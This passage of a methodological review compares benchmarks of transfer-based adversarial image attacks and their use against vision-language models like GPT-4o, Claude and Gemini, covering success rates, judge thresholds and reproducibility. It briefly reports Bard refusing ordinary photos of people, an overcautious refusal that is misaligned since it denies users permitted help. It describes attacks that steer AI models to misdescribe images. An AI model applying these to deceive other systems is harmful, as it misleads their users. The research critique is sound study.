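| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| BSR | 94.4% | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | 96.9% | 70.5% | 60.5% |

EMI-FGSM would win by 11.9 points in a paper that tested only the convolutional networks, but VMI-FGSM would win by 2.3 points if the paper tested only the transformers. At these averages, EMI-FGSM would lead on a mixed set of models unless the set had more than five transformers for every convolutional network.

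VMI-FGSM's lead on transformers comes mainly from ViT, where it succeeds on 31.9% of images and EMI-FGSM on 25.2%. That gap is too large to be due to chance in which images were chosen. The two attacks are almost equal on Swin, and EMI-FGSM is slightly ahead on Visformer, so knowing that a victim model is a transformer isn't enough to predict which attack will succeed more often.

The other rows contain similar reversals. DeCoWA warps the image elastically before computing each gradient, while BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. DeCoWA does better on the convolutional networks and the defences, but BSR does better on the transformers by more than six points. TIM is MI-FGSM with blurred gradients. Blurring beat the contest's three leading defences in 2019, and it still helps against defences, mostly because it raises success against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%, but it makes the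 attack weaker on transformers.

A single attack's success rate varies just as much between victim models. The same MI-FGSM adversarial examples fool VGG-16 on 57.9% of the images and ViT on 14.5%. Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM in 2018 only on convolutional networks, as was standard at the time, so their rates give little idea of how well it would work against a transformer.

The published averages in TransferAttack also include the surrogate, although success there is not transfer. This can reverse the order of targeted attacks, most of which transfer poorly. SU, the cropping method by Wei and colleagues, averages 10.8%, and IDAA, which mixes local parts of the image, averages 8.7%. But SU succeeds on its surrogate 100% of the time, compared with 34.3% for IDAA. On the other twelve models, IDAA averages 6.6% and SU averages 3.4%.

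### Do newer attacks beat older ones?

Attacks listed later in the benchmark do not always score higher than earlier ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average than its 52.7%. Wang and colleagues cite AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%) as signs that earlier papers made unfair comparisons. Among attacks that transform the image, they use DEM as the baseline, which averages gradients over copies resized by different factors and reaches 68.1%. Seven of the fifteen attacks listed after DEM score lower, which they attribute to authors ignoring related baselines.

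The general complaint is convincing, but AI-FGTM is a poor example of it. The paper that introduced it, *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020), appeared before VMI-FGSM was published in 2021, so it could hardly have used VMI-FGSM as a baseline. AI-FGTM also computes one gradient per step, whereas VMI-FGSM as published computes about twenty. MI-FGSM is a fairer baseline because it is older and also computes one gradient per step. AI-FGTM still does worse than MI-FGSM, but only by two points.

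AI-FGTM also aimed to make its changes harder to see, which a success rate does not measure. In one comparison in the 2020 paper, using it in place of the usual momentum steps raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 26.81 to 28.64 decibels. This ratio is a logarithmic measure of the mean squared change to the image, which fell by about a third. All the attacks in TransferAttack obey the same limit on how much each pixel value can change, but some use more of that limit than others.

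Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, used TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than thirty attacks, to test how much computing extra gradients strengthens an attack. They studied VT (the variance tuning in VMI-FGSM), IR and TAIG, which all average many gradients per step. For each method, they built a plain baseline that altered the input in the same way and computed the same number of gradients, but left out the method's own idea. Averaged over ten surrogates, all three baselines were stronger than the published methods. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging over altered inputs may explain most of the improvement originally credited to the methods' own ideas.

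This casts doubt on many of the gains in TransferAttack, where many of the best attacks average gradients over several points or transformed copies. The tables don't report computation, though Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers do so. They also acknowledge that many recent attacks get their strength from extra gradients.

### Comparing attacks of different kinds

Wang and colleagues sort the attacks into six categories by the part of the procedure they change, such as the gradient, the input image, the loss or the surrogate. They advise against ranking attacks from different categories together, because an attacker can use several at once. For example, they ran the input transformations on top of MI-FGSM, which is itself a gradient-based attack, so a transformation that outperforms another gradient-based attack does so with the help of MI-FGSM. It is more useful to test whether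 the transformation and the other attack work better together.

Combining attacks often makes them stronger. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 98 pairs in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark with thirty transfer attacks, and found that most pairs were stronger than either attack alone. Pairs that included SIA, the best single untargeted attack, had an average success rate of 75.1%, and the best pair reached 78.5%. But adding another technique can also weaken an attack. Li and colleagues combined five known techniques: random noise, deleting patches of the perturbation, random resizing, shifting and a form of momentum. The victims' average accuracy fell from 91.6% with plain I-FGSM to 42.4%. When they added Admix, which blends in a second image and rescales the result, accuracy rose to 44.1%, although Admix is a strong attack by itself. They suspect that so many alterations produced images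 unlike any the surrogate had been trained on.

An attack's category can also be a poor guide to its rank. Wang and colleagues' table suggests that input transformations designed for untargeted attacks generally outperform those designed for targeted ones, even when given a target class, although the paper states the opposite. L2T, designed for untargeted attacks, has the highest average in the targeted setting, 56.6%, against 41.3% for the best specialised method. The five general-purpose attacks average about 32%, and the four specialised ones about 21%.

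### The same name for different models

A name such as "ResNet-50" refers to an architecture, which can have several sets of trained weights. Torchvision, a software library from which many researchers download their models, has released newer weights for the ResNet family. According to Wang and colleagues, these weights were trained with stronger data augmentation, which made the networks more robust. They recommend the newer weights but do not measure how much the change affects success rates. The ResNet-50 in BlackboxBench has an accuracy of 76.15% on unaltered images, which suggests that it uses the older weights. The two benchmarks may therefore use different networks under the name "ResNet-50".

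Three of the victim models in TA-Bench, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, share an architecture but were trained differently. When Li and colleagues attacked them with the same adversarial examples, made on ResNet-50, the success rates were 51.7%, 52.4% and 63.2%. Training alone can evidently change the success rate by more than eleven points, which is more than most new attacks gain over their rivals. The difference between two releases of one ResNet could be smaller or larger.

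Weights may also help explain a conflict between published results on the DEV set. Wei and colleagues reported that a targeted attack with the usual loss, made on ResNet-50 with 300 steps, succeeded on VGG-16 for 29.4% of the images. SU, their improvement on that attack, reaches only 6.2% on VGG-16 in TransferAttack. The logit attack by Zhao and colleagues reaches the target class on its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time in TransferAttack, although a long white-box attack should nearly always succeed. A more robust ResNet-50 could produce both low success rates. Other differences could too, since Wei and colleagues combined their attack with random resizing and blurred gradients. Nobody has separated the causes.

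Attack names can be ambiguous too. In TransferAttack, PI-FGSM is a "patch-wise" attack that spreads any change exceeding the limit to neighbouring pixels. In TA-Bench, it is a momentum attack that computes each gradient at a point further along the direction of the previous one.

### Image size and file format

Wang and colleagues shrank the DEV images to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves an attack 44% fewer values to change. Zheng and colleagues varied the size from 32 to 400 pixels a side and found that attacks were less successful on smaller images. They argue that an attacker with fewer values to change must change each one more to reach another class. Shrinking an image also makes victims less accurate before any attack, which would raise an ordinary untargeted success rate. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured how much the perturbation raised the error rate.

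A victim model may resize images again before it classifies them. ResNet-50 normally scales an image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, so the network sees about 77% of the picture and the attacker's changes near the edges are cropped out. Many authors skip this step and feed the altered image straight to the victim. Li and colleagues measured the effect with I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50. When each victim prepared images in its own way, average accuracy under attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Because the attack was already weak, this rise of 1.6 points removed roughly an eighth of its successes.

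The file format matters less at the usual limit of 16/255. Some papers test adversarial examples with decimal pixel values, which an attacker would have to round to save as an ordinary picture. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that rounding can undo an attack and make even the surrogate's answer correct again. The risk is greatest for attacks that look for the smallest change that works. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, or one thirty-second of the limit, so it should seldom matter on the DEV set.

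Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG preserves whole-number pixel values exactly, but JPG discards fine detail to save space. This can weaken a perturbation, much as a defence would, or push some pixel values past the perturbation limit. Papers that save their images should state which format they used, and PNG is better for comparisons.

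### Steps, limits and the basic attack

The ranking also depends on the number of steps. Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the DEV set for 10 to 400 steps. MI-FGSM and other momentum attacks did best at ten steps, the number their inventors had suggested, and weakened after that. Most other attacks improved until about fifty steps and then levelled off. A ten-step comparison therefore favours momentum attacks, because many of the others would still improve with more steps.

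Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to gradients that accumulate in the running total and move the image in an outdated direction. Consistent with this, using smaller steps or occasionally resetting the total brought the success rate at fifty steps close to or above its ten-step level.

The perturbation limit can also affect the ranking. For most attacks in BlackboxBench, the success rate rose with the limit at about the same pace, so their order hardly changed. But four attacks (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) did poorly at small limits and very well at large ones. All four try to remove features of the true class or add those of another, and the researchers argue that such meaningful changes need a larger limit. In their example, an attack with a large limit turned a dam into a "bubble", but the bubble-like patterns worked only once they were conspicuous. The usual limit of 16/255 favors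 attacks of this kind.

The largest reversal comes from changing the optimisation routine that a method runs on. Many methods replace only the loss or the surrogate and take their steps with a basic attack such as I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Li and colleagues tested such methods twice, first on plain I-FGSM and then on their combination of five techniques. The table shows the success rates, converted from accuracy, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, next to the averages from TransferAttack.

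| Method | TransferAttack (DEV set) | TA-Bench, I-FGSM | TA-Bench, five techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | 86.4% | 51.5% | 48.9% |
| MoreBayesian | 74.1% | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 27.4% | 68.0% |
| NAA | 40.5% | 29.7% | 62.0% |
| None | 38.3% | 12.2% | 64.3% |

DRA, MoreBayesian and LGV all retrain the surrogate so that attacks on it transfer better. With I-FGSM, DRA does best, followed by MoreBayesian and then LGV, the same order as on the DEV set. With the stronger combined routine, DRA does worst of the three and has a lower success rate than the routine alone. NAA, which attacks the surrogate's most important internal features, more than doubles the success rate of I-FGSM but slightly lowers that of the combined routine.

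Several of these methods and the five techniques probably fix the same problem, which is that I-FGSM tends to overfit its surrogate, so once one has fixed it, the other adds little. This supports Li and colleagues' recommendation to test an idea on a strong basic attack to show that it is new. Most results on the DEV set come from MI-FGSM, which is a relatively weak basic attack.

An attack's ranking can also depend heavily on the surrogate. LinBP changes how gradients pass backwards through a network. When it was added to the five techniques with ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, the victims' average accuracy was 18.8%, almost the best result in the study. With EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate, accuracy was 90.1%, far worse for the attacker than the 53.0% that the five techniques achieved without LinBP.

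### Do other benchmarks rank attacks the same way?

The four studies agree only in part, and mostly where their designs are similar. The study with the most victim models, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), is in the last column of the next table.

| | TransferAttack | BlackboxBench | TA-Bench | Fenaux and colleagues |
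|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | DEV set | DEV set | 5,000 from ILSVRC validation | 5,000 from ImageNet |
| Perturbation limit | 16/255 | 0.03 (about 7.7/255) | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Usual surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 in the main results | Ten, one at a time | Undefended and defended models |
| Victims | 12 | 17 | 9 per surrogate, then 15 more | 68 undefended, 17 defended |

BlackboxBench agrees well with TransferAttack. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues name SIA the best attack that transforms the input, PGN the best that changes the optimisation, NAA the best that works on hidden features and DRA the best that alters the surrogate. Among the attacks that both benchmarks tested, the same four lead their categories in TransferAttack, though NAA only narrowly. This agreement is reassuring because the benchmarks use different limits and victims, but both use the DEV set, so it doesn't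 show whether the ranking would hold for other photographs.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the attacks on five other sets of 1,000 images, each drawn at random from ImageNet's validation images with one image per class. The order of the attacks stayed much the same. Redrawing the images at random seems to affect a ranking less than changing the victim models, the surrogate or the basic attack.

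The ranking in TA-Bench depends on which of its two basic attacks is used. With I-FGSM, it agrees with the DEV set ranking on the methods that retrain the surrogate, but it puts NAA above SGM, whereas TransferAttack puts SGM above NAA. With the other basic attack, which uses the five techniques, SGM ranks above NAA and DRA falls behind the other two retraining methods. Both TA-Bench runs used the same photographs, so the photographs cannot have caused these changes.

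The results in the study by Fenaux and colleagues differ more clearly from those on the DEV set. The study reports how often victim models misclassify both the altered and the unaltered images. The table gives the difference between these two rates, which is the damage done by the attack, in percentage points for the five attacks that also appear in TransferAttack.

| Attack | TransferAttack average | Undefended victims, undefended surrogate | Defended victims, undefended surrogate | Defended victims, defended surrogate |
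|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 91.2% | +43.7 | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| PGN | 70.6% | +41.4 | +1.9 | +7.7 |
| CDTP | 69.6% | +39.0 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| LGV | 58.8% | +38.9 | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Admix | 56.6% | +46.9 | +2.2 | +7.6 |

Admix ranks last of the five attacks on the DEV set but first on the 68 undefended victims. OPS beats PGN by twenty points on the DEV set and by little more than two on the 68 victims. The two tests differ in the number of victims and also in the limit, which is a quarter of the usual one in the second test. Fenaux and colleagues also ran each attack from the surrogates named in its original paper where they could, so the choice of surrogate may have helped or hurt an attack. Their table is good evidence that the order on the DEV set does not carry over to other conditions, but it cannot show which condition changed the order.

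The last column uses a surrogate of medium robustness among the defended models the researchers collected. Strong attacks were much more effective against defended victims when the surrogate was also defended. The best of the nine attacks added 3.7 points of error with an undefended surrogate and 8.2 with a defended one. The top attack also depended on which defended surrogate the researchers used. PGN did best with the least robust of three, VNI-FGSM (a relative of VMI-FGSM) with the middle one, and Admix with the most robust.

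Fenaux and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates underestimate the danger to defended models. That criticism applies to most rows in TransferAttack, where the surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker who suspects a defence could download a defended model and use it as the surrogate instead.

Attacks that use several surrogates face the same problem. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) compared such attacks in 17 settings, including robust victims and varied pairings of surrogates and victims. It found that existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings, and that methods which refine the attack by querying the victim gained little or nothing from the queries, contrary to earlier claims.

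## How are the images used to test vision-language models?

A vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Its answers don't come from a fixed list of 1,000 labels, so a researcher can't just compare them with the true label or the target class. "A small dog asleep on a sofa" may be a good description of a photograph that ImageNet labels with a particular breed. To test such a model on the DEV set, a researcher first has to decide which descriptions count as wrong and, for a targeted attack, which count as hitting the target.

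### Three ways for Bard to fail

An early test of this kind, in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), was an untargeted attack on Google's chatbot Bard. The researchers picked 100 DEV images at random and altered each one to push the surrogates' internal features as far as possible from those of the original. They sorted Bard's faulty answers into misdescription, "blindness" and refusal. At a limit of 16/255, their own attack led to 12 misdescriptions, 27 cases of blindness and 4 refusals. At 32/255, the counts were 28, 38 and 4.

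If no answer belongs to two categories, the success rate at 16/255 is 12% counting only misdescriptions, 39% counting blindness as well, and 43% counting refusals too. Refusals are the hardest to interpret, because Bard also refused ordinary pictures. *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (2023) records it answering questions about unaltered photographs with "Sorry, I can't help with images of people yet." If one of the hundred DEV images showed a person, Bard might have refused it before any attack. Testing the unaltered images first would show how many refusals the attack caused.

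Dong and several of the same researchers tested Bard again later in 2023. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 result as 22% success and 5% refusals, so Dong's group also counted refusals separately in that study.

### A second model as judge

Li and colleagues (not the team behind TA-Bench) introduced an attack called M-Attack, and most later studies copy their test. The attack is targeted, but its target is a second photograph instead of a class. The test has five steps.

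1. Pair each DEV image with a target image.
2. Alter the DEV image, within the perturbation limit, until the surrogates respond to it much as they do to the target image.
3. Ask the victim to describe the altered image and, separately, the target image.
4. Ask a judge, usually GPT-4o, to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.
5. Count a success if the score is above a threshold.

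M-Attack used 100 DEV images, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3. It succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The threshold is generous, since the judge is told to give scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that are "related but not highly similar", and scores above 0.5 only to descriptions of the same subject. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, therefore raised the threshold to 0.5 when they tested their method, FOA-Attack. They used all 1,000 DEV images at the same size and limit. FOA-Attack succeeded on 77.3% of them against GPT-4.1, 75.1% against GPT-4o, 53.4% against Gemini 2.0, 15.8% against Claude 3.7 and 11.9% against Claude 3.5.

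Li and colleagues proposed a second measure, the keyword matching rate. People label each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checks which of them, or words of similar meaning, appear in the victim's description of the altered image. An attack can pass at three levels, by matching at least a quarter of the keywords, at least half, or all of them. The keywords are the same for every victim. The similarity test instead uses each victim's own description of the target image, so a bad description changes what the attack has to achieve.

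### One set of descriptions, several success rates

Suppose that five altered photographs all have the cake picture as their target. The descriptions and scores here are invented.

| Victim's description of the altered image | Similarity score | Keywords matched |
|---|---|---|
| A child eating a slice of chocolate cake | 0.9 | 3 of 3 |
| A little girl at a table with a cake | 0.7 | 2 of 3 |
| A birthday cake with candles | 0.4 | 1 of 3 |
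| Two children playing in a park | 0.2 | 1 of 3 |
| A geyser erupting | 0.0 | 0 of 3 |

The success rate is 60% (3/5) at a threshold of 0.3 and 40% (2/5) at 0.5. The keyword matching rates are 80%, 40% and 20%.

The threshold makes a similar difference in real results. Both teams rescored their descriptions at several thresholds. These are the success rates on GPT-4o with 1,000 images. The figures for the first two attacks come from Li and colleagues, and those for the third come from Jia and colleagues. AnyAttack is an older method.

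| Threshold | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 57.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 37.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 11.2% |

FOA-Attack outperforms M-Attack at every level when both are tested with the same threshold and the full set of images. A reader who compared the two papers' main results, 95% for M-Attack and 75.1% for FOA-Attack, would probably conclude that M-Attack was stronger.

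The threshold can also change which attack ranks higher within one table. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack beats M-Attack 21.1% to 19.4% at a threshold of 0.3 but loses 4.6% to 5.5% at 0.4. Jia and colleagues found the same reversal between 0.3 and 0.5, though the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

The success rate may even depend on whether the rule is "at least 0.5" or "above 0.5", because the judge tends to give certain scores. In Li and colleagues' results, the success rates at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 are identical for both attacks and all three victims, so no score fell between those thresholds. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's rate then drops by 21.5 points between 0.5 and 0.6. If many of those scores were exactly 0.5, "at least 0.5" would give a much higher rate than "above 0.5". *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source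 MLLMs* (2026) counts a score of 0.5 as a success, but *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) does not.

Keyword matching can also mislead, because common words can match by chance. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an old attack that had almost no effect on GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate was 1% by similarity score, but GPT-6 Astra's descriptions still matched at least one keyword for 14% of the images. Unaltered photographs would probably match about as often, so the lowest keyword level needs a baseline.

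### Where do the targets come from?

Most of these tests do not use the target classes supplied with the DEV set. Jia and colleagues drew their 1,000 target images at random from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions. The two 2026 papers with different rules for a score of 0.5 also take their targets from MS COCO. One tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other tested fifteen. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses 100 MS COCO targets. For each target, it uses twenty DEV images to compute a single shared alteration and thirty others to test it.

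A target can also be a piece of text. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) pairs 1,000 ImageNet photographs, not DEV images, with random MS COCO descriptions. It uses an image generator to turn the descriptions into pictures for the attack to imitate. It reports one success rate for fooling the victim model at all and another for making it produce the target.

Researchers can still use the supplied classes by checking whether a model's answer contains a class name. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) does this on all 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, counting an attack as successful when the model outputs the image's target class. An attack tuned to GPT-4o succeeded on 86.5% of the images against GPT-4o and 4.5% against Claude 3.7. A version tuned to Claude 3.7 succeeded on only 18.5% against Claude 3.7 but 62.5% against GPT-4o.

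Target images differ in difficulty, as target classes do. Zhao and colleagues, most of whom also worked on M-Attack, noticed that their successful attacks tended to use neat target images with the subject near the centre.

It isn't always clear which target images a paper used. Zhao and colleagues write that both their source and target images come from the competition's dataset. But for a test on 1,000 pairs, they reuse altered images released for the same pairs by Jia and colleagues, who took their targets from MS COCO. A published list of file names would show which targets were used.

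Attacks may also receive different amounts of information about the target. M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues' method, searches MS COCO for pictures that resemble the target image and imitates those as well. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* switched this search off so that every attack had one target image. It also used the same 1,000 pairs for all the main attacks and victim models, so their results can be compared image by image.

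### A hundred pairs or a thousand?

Queries to commercial models cost money, and many results come from only 100 pairs. With that many pairs and a success rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends almost ten percentage points on either side. Several papers tested the same attack on both 100 and 1,000 pairs.

| Attack and victim | Threshold | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | 0.3 | 95% | 86.8% |
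| M-Attack, GPT-4o (Jia and colleagues) | 0.5 | 73% | 60.3% |
| FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | 0.5 | 81% | 75.1% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra | 0.3 | 60% | 53% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 61% | 52% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Luna | 0.3 | 76% | 61% |

The smaller set gives the higher rate in every row. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as M-Attack's rate on GPT-6 Luna, which was 24% on the hundred pairs and 32% on the thousand. But if the hundred pairs had been drawn at random separately for each paper, the smaller set should have given the lower rate more often. Perhaps the papers share the same hundred pairs, and those happen to be easy. The M-Attack paper reports an "Over 90% Success Rate" against GPT-4o and two other models in its subtitle, but for GPT-4o the rate is over 90% only on the hundred pairs.

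Zhao and colleagues conclude from their larger test that the ranking holds, and M-Attack-V2 does stay in first place on all five victim models they retested. The smaller test can detect a twenty-point lead but is too small to confirm a five-point one.

### Victims that change

Companies update and replace their commercial models, so attack results on them can go out of date. With 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models rose from 95% on GPT-4o to 98% on GPT-5, then fell to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. On Anthropic's models, it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT models therefore went from being easier to attack than Claude models in 2025 to being harder a year later.

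Zhao and colleagues also changed the judge, using GPT-4o for the older victim models and GPT-6.1 Sol for the new ones. A stricter or more lenient judge may explain part of the shift but hardly all of it, since the rate fell for one company's models and rose for the other's. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the victim models, so it rated its own descriptions.

Success rates in the same paper vary between tests, even at the same perturbation limit of 16/255. M-Attack-V2 succeeds on GPT-6 Astra 60% of the time in the main results and 68% in a test of different perturbation limits. On GPT-6 Luna, the figures are 76% and 58%. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the differences. They queried these models with the default sampling settings, under which a model may describe the same picture differently each time. But even if the two runs were entirely independent, chance would rarely produce an 18-point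 gap with 100 images.

### Refusals and vague answers

A refusal normally counts as a failure in a targeted test, because "I can't help with that" doesn't resemble a description of the target image. But if the victim refuses to describe both pictures, the judge receives two nearly identical refusals and, under its instructions, should give them a high score, so the attack would count as a success. The judge's prompt, which Li and colleagues and Jia and colleagues print in full, has no rule for this case. A researcher could avoid the problem by checking the target descriptions first and leaving out any pair whose target the victim won't describe.

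Vague answers are more common. When Li and colleagues examined failed attacks by three earlier methods, they found words such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's answers and in 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's. In many of these cases, the model clearly did not recognise the source image. The similarity test still counts these attacks as failures, though an untargeted test like the one on Bard might count them as successes.

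The score also overstates some successes. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes identified part of a picture as abnormal and zoomed in on it, but that its final answer still matched the target image. The judge compares only the subjects of the two descriptions, so warning the user about the abnormality would make little difference to the score.

### Which results could someone still reproduce?

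Nobody can repeat the Bard experiment, because Google has replaced Bard with Gemini. Researchers can repeat experiments on other commercial models only if the paper names the version it used and the company still offers it. Zhao and colleagues give a dated version for o3 (o3-2025-04-16), which identifies the model more precisely than the product name does.

Independent measurements can agree well while a model remains available. Jia and colleagues tested M-Attack on GPT-4o with 1,000 images and got 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, the same as Li and colleagues had published. At a threshold of 0.5, they got 60.3%, compared with the original 61.4%.

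The results most likely to stay reproducible are those on models with downloadable weights, such as the Qwen and LLaVA models in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues ran two open models with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next word, so the same picture should always give the same description. But the judge is a commercial model, and once it is withdrawn, nobody can recompute the scores. Authors could prevent this by publishing the attacked models' descriptions, which any later judge could rate again.

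Li and colleagues have released their altered images, as have Jia and colleagues. Testing a new model on these images is easy and useful, but it doesn't check the original results. Missing files can make even this kind of test hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack, its generated target pictures were not available, so they used the target photograph itself, which is the fallback in the official code. The attack succeeded on 1% to 4% of the pairs, and it is impossible to tell how much of that failure is due to the substitution.
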